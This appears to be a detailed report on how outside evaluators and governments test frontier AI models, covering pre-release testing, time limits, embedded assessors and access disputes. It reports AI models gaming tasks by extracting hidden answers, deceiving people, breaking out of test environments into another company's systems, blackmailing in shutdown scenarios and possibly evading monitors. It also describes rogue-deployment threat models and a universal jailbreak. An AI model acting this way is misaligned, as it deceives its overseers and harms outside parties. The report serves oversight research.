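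A broader programme would also bring in more weak reports, which staff would have to read. The standard form should help, since they can quickly set aside a report that lacks a model version or a prompt. But a flaw report doesn't oblige the developer to fix anything. The researcher's main leverage is the freedom to publish, so a disclosure programme also needs a deadline after which the researcher can do so.

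## Testing models before release

By the time a researcher reports a flaw in a released model, it may already have harmed users, so developers let a few external evaluators test some models before release. Nobody can buy access to these models yet, so the evaluators depend on the developer for access and usually for the timetable.

### How a pre-release evaluation runs

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its launch. One of these groups, which later became METR, examined whether the model could act on its own in dangerous ways, such as copying itself to other computers. The group tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and it never had access to the final one. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later described this work and a similar test of Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to consider them audits.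 The tests were confidential, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release.

Evaluations now follow a fairly regular sequence, which starts with the developer choosing evaluators according to the dangers it wants them to look for. OpenAI explained its choices for o3 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The American and British government institutes tested o3's abilities in hacking and biology. METR tested how well the model worked on its own, Pattern Labs tested it on simulated network attacks, and Apollo Research looked for deception. Of two other companies that answered the same questions about their own models, one had commissioned no outside tests before release and the other would not name its testers.

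After an evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, the developer gives the evaluator API access to a checkpoint. OpenAI's testers received early checkpoints of o3 and later the final release candidates. Some could switch off the filters or use a helpful-only version. They could send more queries than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number.

The evaluator then runs its tests and may also ask the developer about things it cannot observe. For GPT-5, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

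The developer gets the results before the public does. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on anything alarming. OpenAI then publishes extracts from an evaluator's report, or its own summary, in the system card. It shows evaluators the summary beforehand but has the final say on the text.

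Some experiments are too large for an outsider to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, and it changed the final procedure in response to their comments. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can catch a bad experimental design, but the reviewers still rely on the developer's data.

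### Practice in 2026

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and had better access than it did for GPT-4. It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also shared information about incidents inside the company.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of software task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

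| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. On AI self-improvement, METR judged that the model was below "Critical", the top danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts it below "High", a lower level. METR's published summary supports only the claim that the model is below "Critical".

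OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. METR reported that the company's review had not changed the text's conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage, and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after Anthropic released the model. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought too coarse.

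That verdict is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access. Anthropic did not end the arrangement afterwards. METR's *Updates* lists October and November reviews of two sections of the company's next risk report.

There is less public information about Google. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions that outside groups had black-box access for "a number of weeks". METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve involved a partnership with a developer, and none concerned a Google model. Google may well have used other testers before its releases.

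### Days and weeks

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but most entries quote the original documents.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
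| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
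| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days, the period the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary for substantially new systems. Many companies and evaluators don't disclose how long testing lasted, so the tests in the table may not be typical.

OpenAI reported a testing period of 15 days for o3 and METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR complained that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model use tools. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted the complaint in April 2025, and OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

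METR's complaint matters because a hurried test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. A tester who runs out of time has not tried the prompts or tools that would have improved the model's results. After six days with o1-preview, METR could report that the model had done no better than the best public ones, but could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities.

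Testers had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute received an early version on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model a week later, on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues say the institute and Apollo had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice".

The same model shows why testers may need longer as models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes about 52,000 prompts that gave the model a chance to deceive people for its own ends, for example by blackmailing an executive who planned to shut it down. The model acted deceptively only twice. But it was also much more likely than its predecessors to suspect a test, and Anthropic admitted that this made its behaviour in realistic situations harder to predict. To rule out that a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test, testers have to build more convincing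 scenarios, which takes more than a few days. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, it expected the experiments it needed to take so long that it declined to give any formal assessment rather than base one on tests it did not trust.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for instance, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Further training can add abilities, so the evaluator's result understates what the released model can do. It can also fix a fault that the evaluator then warns the public about.

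Suppose a checkpoint completes 100 of 500 hacking tasks, or 20%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, but it accounts only for chance in that checkpoint's attempts. If the developer trains the model for two more weeks before release, the released model could complete 40% of the tasks even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

The evaluator could check whether the earlier report is badly out of date by giving the final version a random 50 of the tasks, which might take a day instead of three weeks. With so few tasks, chance alone can move the score by about 11 points in either direction, so the smaller test would probably detect a rise to 40% but would usually miss one to 25%.

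Waiting for the final version of a model would delay its release. Testing an unfinished checkpoint first and repeating a sample of the tests on the final version is a sensible compromise if the developer leaves time for the repeat tests and identifies in the system card which version produced each result.

### Government institutes as testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from several companies before release. They don't depend on developers' fees, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that affect private evaluators. But they have had no more time for testing than private evaluators have. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK institute had three working days.

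The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 exposed a further weakness. The British institute found it more capable at individual hacking tasks than any model it had tested before. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI intended to release the model to the public anyway and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past those safeguards generally rather than for a single question.

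OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the new ones blocked every serious jailbreak verified so far. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other defences, such as banning suspicious accounts. He objected that a private company made the final decision and had no duty to listen to the institute.

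The criticism is fair, and the first half of it is easy to address. Blocking known jailbreaks does not show that an expert couldn't find another. Since the first one took six hours, even a few extra days with the final configuration would have allowed a serious second attempt. The institute's work was still valuable, because OpenAI repaired a fault that users might otherwise have found first. Better access would not settle whether a government body should be able to stop a release.

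### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A test timed to a model's release also misses any damage the model does while only the company's staff are using it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR added that if a later model seemed to behave better, it might only have learned to avoid detection, and outsiders could not tell without deep access to the company's internal systems.

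METR therefore began to assess whole companies periodically instead of single models at launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

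METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' capabilities. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were considerably weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

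Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and a determined attacker could disable or fool it. Some of this evidence came from a METR researcher working inside Anthropic.

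METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

No company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's contracts for some earlier evaluations. But the companies kept other ways to influence it:

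- Until it had approved the disclosure of any of its information, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone.
- A company could remove or anonymise its non-public information. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR made small corrections and additions in response but did not ask for approval.

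METR acknowledged that, because of these terms, it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor important to the assessment, and had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A reader of the report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

The most troubling term is that companies could withdraw without anyone being told, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to do so. All four named companies stayed, so the term didn't necessarily distort their results, but readers can't know whether a fifth began and withdrew. METR could have prevented this by naming the participants at the start, though some might then have refused to join. The concession was probably worth making for a first attempt. Now that four companies have completed the process without obvious harm, METR has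 a stronger case for asking them to commit publicly before testing begins.

### Internal models for outsiders' own research

Evaluators get temporary access to internal models so they can assess them. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that outside safety researchers should also be able to use these models for their own work, because AI increasingly does research and people with better models will get more done. The essay predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It calls for parity, meaning that selected outsiders would get roughly the same models as a developer's own employees.

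A three-month lag matters little while models improve slowly, but it matters much more if progress accelerates. The essay illustrates this with figures from a forecast of AI progress, which show how many times faster software research would go with the help of different models. The two lagging figures for 2028 are guesses.

| Date in the forecast | Newest internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older |
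|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, insiders would have a 1.4-fold advantage in June 2028, which would grow to about 20-fold in less than a year. These numbers are highly speculative, and the essay concedes that they probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it does software research. The argument requires only the weaker assumption that progress speeds up.

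One commenter doubted that companies would keep their best models private, since they need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. The essay's author thought it only about 10% likely that the models of mid-2026 would be the last on general sale. The evidence so far supports the commenter, because Anthropic has since put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale. But safeguards can still limit what outside researchers can do with a public model. One AI control researcher reported that cybersecurity filters had become a huge obstacle, and another had requests blocked while only reviewing strategy documents.

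Security is a more serious objection, because every additional user could leak something or misuse the model. A supporter of the proposal replied that the added risk would be small if the outsiders given access numbered, say, a fifth of the employees who already have it. This is plausible if the outsiders work under the same controls as employees. The supporter also pointed out that companies have their own reasons to build interfaces that are safe even when an employee is untrustworthy, and that outsiders could use them too.

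The commenters also disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal any special access they have. Some thought secrecy protects evaluators from hackers and spares developers many requests from other groups. Others replied that developers can easily turn such requests down, and that the public needs to know if an evaluator lacks the access to do its job. The second view is more persuasive, at least for models already on sale. If evaluators keep their access secret to make it easier for developers to grant, nobody else can judge whether that access is adequate.

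Giving outside researchers the same access as ordinary employees would be less useful to those who study the models themselves, since an ordinary employee's account might not let them fine-tune a model or see its internals.

### Who is left out

Nearly everyone on the essay's long list of suitable outsiders works on AI safety or on steering the technology towards good outcomes. The evaluators in the table of testing periods are also a small group, and developers asked them about hacking, biological weapons, autonomy and deception. This process has no role for a linguist who doubts that a new model understands word order, and it would have had none for Thrush if Google had tested Imagen this way in 2022.

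Some outside researchers do get to test a model before its release, as the ARC-AGI team did with o3. But a developer has more reason to admit researchers whose test it expects its model to do well on than to admit sceptics.

When evaluators have only a week, it is reasonable to test for dangers first, because the risk of biological weapons must be checked before release, while a wrong score for word order can be corrected afterward. But if the developer announces a model without releasing it, the capability checks may never happen. The developer has already built an API for its evaluators, and a benchmark team would need much less access than they do. The team could use the API for a day, with the ordinary filters on and a cap on the number of queries.

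## Assessors working inside the company

Testers who use a model through an API can see how it answers, but not what the developer lets it do on the company's own computers, who checks that work, or how the model behaved halfway through training. To find out, a few evaluators have begun sending staff to work inside developers as embedded assessors. These assessors usually sit in the developer's offices, use its equipment and can speak to at least some of its employees.

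### What testers miss from outside

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and in August the press reported a similar case at Meta. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

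The danger also depends on what the model has access to. A model that can only answer questions is less of a threat than the same model with passwords to the computers that train its successor. An outside tester can measure what the model can do, but doesn't know which passwords it has or how quickly anyone would notice if it misused them.

A developer can describe such things in writing, but an accurate summary may leave out the detail that matters. GovAI gives the example of OpenAI, which has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. Yet monitoring did not catch the Hugging Face incident, because the relevant monitors didn't cover the tests in which it happened. (OpenAI has since widened their coverage.) A reader could not have known from the percentage alone whether the missed activity was the dangerous part.

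An evaluator who gets only the finished model may also miss problems that appeared earlier. GovAI notes that a model can begin to work covertly against its instructions during training and later stop showing signs of it, for instance because it has learned to word its reasoning innocently. With a series of checkpoints, the evaluator could watch the signs appear and fade, and ask what the developer changed in between. A model's behaviour can change a lot between checkpoints. During one phase of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%.

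In principle, a developer could copy its internal set-up for a remote evaluator. But the developer changes its models, tools and permissions all the time, so the copy would soon be out of date. The evaluator would also struggle to check whether the copy had ever been accurate.

### What an assessor can see inside

GovAI divides an embedded assessor's sources into systems, staff and documents, and the assessor can use each to find mistakes in the others. Suppose a company's policy says that an engineer reviews every serious warning about an AI agent within an hour. An embedded assessor can compare the policy with the logged review times and ask the engineers who is on duty at 3 a.m., while a remote evaluator might receive only the policy.

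Working on site can also make deep access safer for the developer. The developer doesn't have to send a key to an unreleased model over the internet, where thieves might steal it as they stole METR's. It can also supply the laptops, provide a locked room and check notes before they leave the building. Banks already do some of this for European Central Bank inspectors, who get lockable offices and read-only access to the relevant systems.

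Assessors working in a company's office can overhear things, and employees may tell an assessor about worries they have not raised with their managers. Written findings carry a legal risk too. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that never lets assessors in avoids that risk, so a voluntary system puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage.

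Outside assessors worked inside AI companies in two short exercises before any company had made a general promise to allow this. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its monitoring of internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another less than a day after METR identified it.

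In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned two days on site but needed six. They relied on AI agents to get through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. These agents were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 of API credit. The assessors could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about a tenth of the activity of the agents under investigation. OpenAI did give them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked.

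### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei made the first pledge, announcing that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He offered an outside team desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

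GovAI's paper, published on 21 September, says assessors should have the same access as staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is more appropriate. This is more precise than "employee-like" access, which could mean the access given to a new salesperson or to a senior researcher.

The open letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed set conditions for the access the companies had offered. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed embedded assessments and proposed its own minimum terms, under which assessors would keep full editorial control, declare conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result.

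OpenAI had still named no partners when Constantin wrote on 22 September, but by the end of the month it had published its own priorities and principles for outside assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if assessors lacked the access or resources they needed, or if their findings had little influence on what a company decided to build next.

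### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research and METR, which had both tested the company's models before; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table draws on Transluce's account and on the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its training rewards success, and reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

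| Assessor | Question | Staff and length | What OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | At first, selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Interpretability researchers | Model internals |
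| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | The first of two planned assessments | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Vetted staff for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; unedited chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

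Apollo's is the most ambitious of these projects. If all six people work full time for the four months, they will put in about 35 times as much work as METR's researcher did at Anthropic in March. Apollo wants to know whether models ever try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It calls this subversion. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

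- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim shows why the depth of access matters. An assessor who reads only a sample of the records can't confirm it, because a single attempt would refute it. If five out of a million transcripts contained an attempt, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of missing all five. To do better, Apollo needs to see the behaviour that OpenAI's systems have already flagged, which OpenAI said it would provide.

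METR's project is narrower, but METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and decide which searches and experiments to try next. OpenAI chose its largest such run to date, so there is less reason to suspect that it picked a flattering one. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is probably useful, but it deserves less weight than an independent verdict. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

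Transluce will review OpenAI's tests and can also run some of its own. It takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project as a first step, which the two organisations intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Who controls the findings

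Contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This is an improvement, but most of what an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to have it redacted. Transluce is allowed to tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

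Apollo's terms are clearer that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding, and readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If, for example, it found that OpenAI's tests catch 80 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model but only 30 of 100 from an internal one, it could publish only the first figure, and the public would think better of the tests than Transluce did. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside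 the company's management would see both figures.

Apollo's reports also can't include information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells an assessor that the team skipped a safety test, Apollo can check the records for the result or ask OpenAI to attest that the test was skipped. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

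The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be wrong or may describe a plan the company dropped. But a conversation is most valuable when it reveals something the records don't show, and in that case the rule leaves the decision to OpenAI. A published refusal would help only if readers could tell roughly what the company had refused to confirm.

OpenAI also approves a list of employees Apollo can talk to, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to accept that condition. GovAI recommends that these agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and protect assessors from retaliation, and employees need that protection at least as much.

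Under its published dispute procedure, Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The procedure lets Transluce take disputes to people who don't run the project, but the published terms don't commit OpenAI to act on Transluce's findings.

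OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor may not take certain jobs. Barring assessors from joining a rival makes it harder for them to carry secrets there, and barring them from joining OpenAI removes a reason to be lenient in the hope of a job. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. Such rules can make recruitment harder, because few people have the necessary skills. They also apply to individuals, so they would not address the conflict of interest when a developer considers buying the organisation that assesses it.

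### The pilots beside GovAI's design

GovAI's paper lists seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment. The pilots do not meet its recommendations on most of these questions, though GovAI accepts shorter reviews as an interim step.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Mostly alignment and monitoring |
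| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees | From selected models and records; Apollo may talk to approved staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Once, with some follow-ups planned |
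| What terms apply? | The developer grants requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares | Transluce can ask for more; OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports the decisions |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One report from Transluce and two from Apollo; broader redactions for Transluce |
| Who hears serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body | For Transluce, executives and the board committee |

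The gap in duration is the easiest to excuse. GovAI wants continuous assessment because companies change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks. Those inspectors work for established agencies, but few organisations are qualified to assess AI developers. If five companies each hosted a permanent team the size of Apollo's, together they would need thirty specialists, many of whom now test models before release. Assessors who stay for years may also grow too close to the people they assess. GovAI suggests that colleagues outside the company review the assessors' findings.

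The limits on information are harder to defend, because OpenAI could relax them without waiting for anyone to train more assessors. Under GovAI's default, the developer grants a request unless it can give a reason not to. Transluce's terms leave the decision to OpenAI, though the promise to publish each decision may discourage it from refusing without a good reason.

The terms for vetting Transluce's staff are less troubling. OpenAI must approve each embedded employee and can screen for conflicts of interest and for security or confidentiality problems. Countries have a similar right to reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI could abuse the right by rejecting a known critic on a pretext, but Transluce would know whom it had proposed and could complain.

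### Whether OpenAI delivered what Altman promised

Transluce wrote on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement, that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had also said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked.

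OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers used.

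Slack is difficult to share because the same channels may contain safety discussions, personal matters and commercial plans. GovAI acknowledges this problem but still includes internal messaging among the sources that assessors should have. OpenAI could open only the channels where staff discuss the models under assessment. Assessors would still see less than an employee does, but they would see how staff talk about a problem before anyone writes the official account.

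Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible assessors, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company might be retreating from the stronger promise. The critics are right about the wording, since ordinary researchers at OpenAI don't need permission to talk to colleagues. Whether the company has broken its promise depends on what follows the pilots, because the pledge would still be worth something if OpenAI honoured it in 2027.

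### The December dispute over scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that he was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

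If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do what it set out to do. Three of its four claims concern tests, internal use and detection, and records from one part of one model's training would reveal little about these. Even the first claim would remain largely unsettled. If training had ten stages and only one rewarded subversion, an assessor who saw one stage at random would have a one in ten chance of seeing it, and if OpenAI picked the stage, nobody outside the company could say what the chance was.

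A more favourable explanation, suggested by Chen's word "initial", is that OpenAI may have meant the narrow access as a beginning. It had announced the assessment in two stages and specified materials only for the first. But even for that stage it had promised a selection of models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Access to one part of one model's training would be less than that. Nightingale reached the same conclusion, writing in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks were still going on in early December, and nobody outside them can tell whether OpenAI had refused the rest or only postponed it.

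The public might not have heard about the disagreement under OpenAI's older contracts, which made their own terms confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. That right made it more reasonable for Apollo to accept a pilot it considered inadequate. Accepting was still risky, because OpenAI could cite Apollo's participation from the day of the announcement, before Apollo knew whether the access was any good.

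### Anthropic, Google and the others

Amodei's plan for a permanent team at Anthropic goes further than OpenAI's pilots. Anthropic could remove material from a report if it was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not because it was unfavourable. METR's exercise in March is encouraging evidence that Anthropic will act on what assessors find, but it lasted only three weeks, and METR's account mentions no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault.

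Other companies' support has been more general. GovAI reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have spoken in favour of embedded assessments. Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but the two embedded assessments that GovAI describes took place at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that wanted to follow them could adopt Transluce's published terms, drop the ban on reporting results about internal models, and let assessors speak to any willing employee.

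## What laws and public agreements require

Apollo and OpenAI could argue over the scope of their assessment because OpenAI had chosen to invite Apollo and the two had negotiated the terms. Governments have begun to require some outside checks and to collect public promises about others. These laws and promises mostly concern serious safety risks and mostly give access to a regulator or to someone the developer picks. None of the main ones, listed below, gives a scientist the right to check a published claim about what a model can do.

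| Rule | Who must act | What outsiders get | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Access to the model, for the European Commission and experts it appoints | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Developers of such models that sign it | "Appropriate" access, for independent external evaluators | Published July 2025 | None of its own |
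| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Necessary materials, for an independent auditor | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | Published documents only | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | Published documents only | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
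| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Undefined access, for an external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Data, for vetted researchers | 29 October 2025 for non-public data | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

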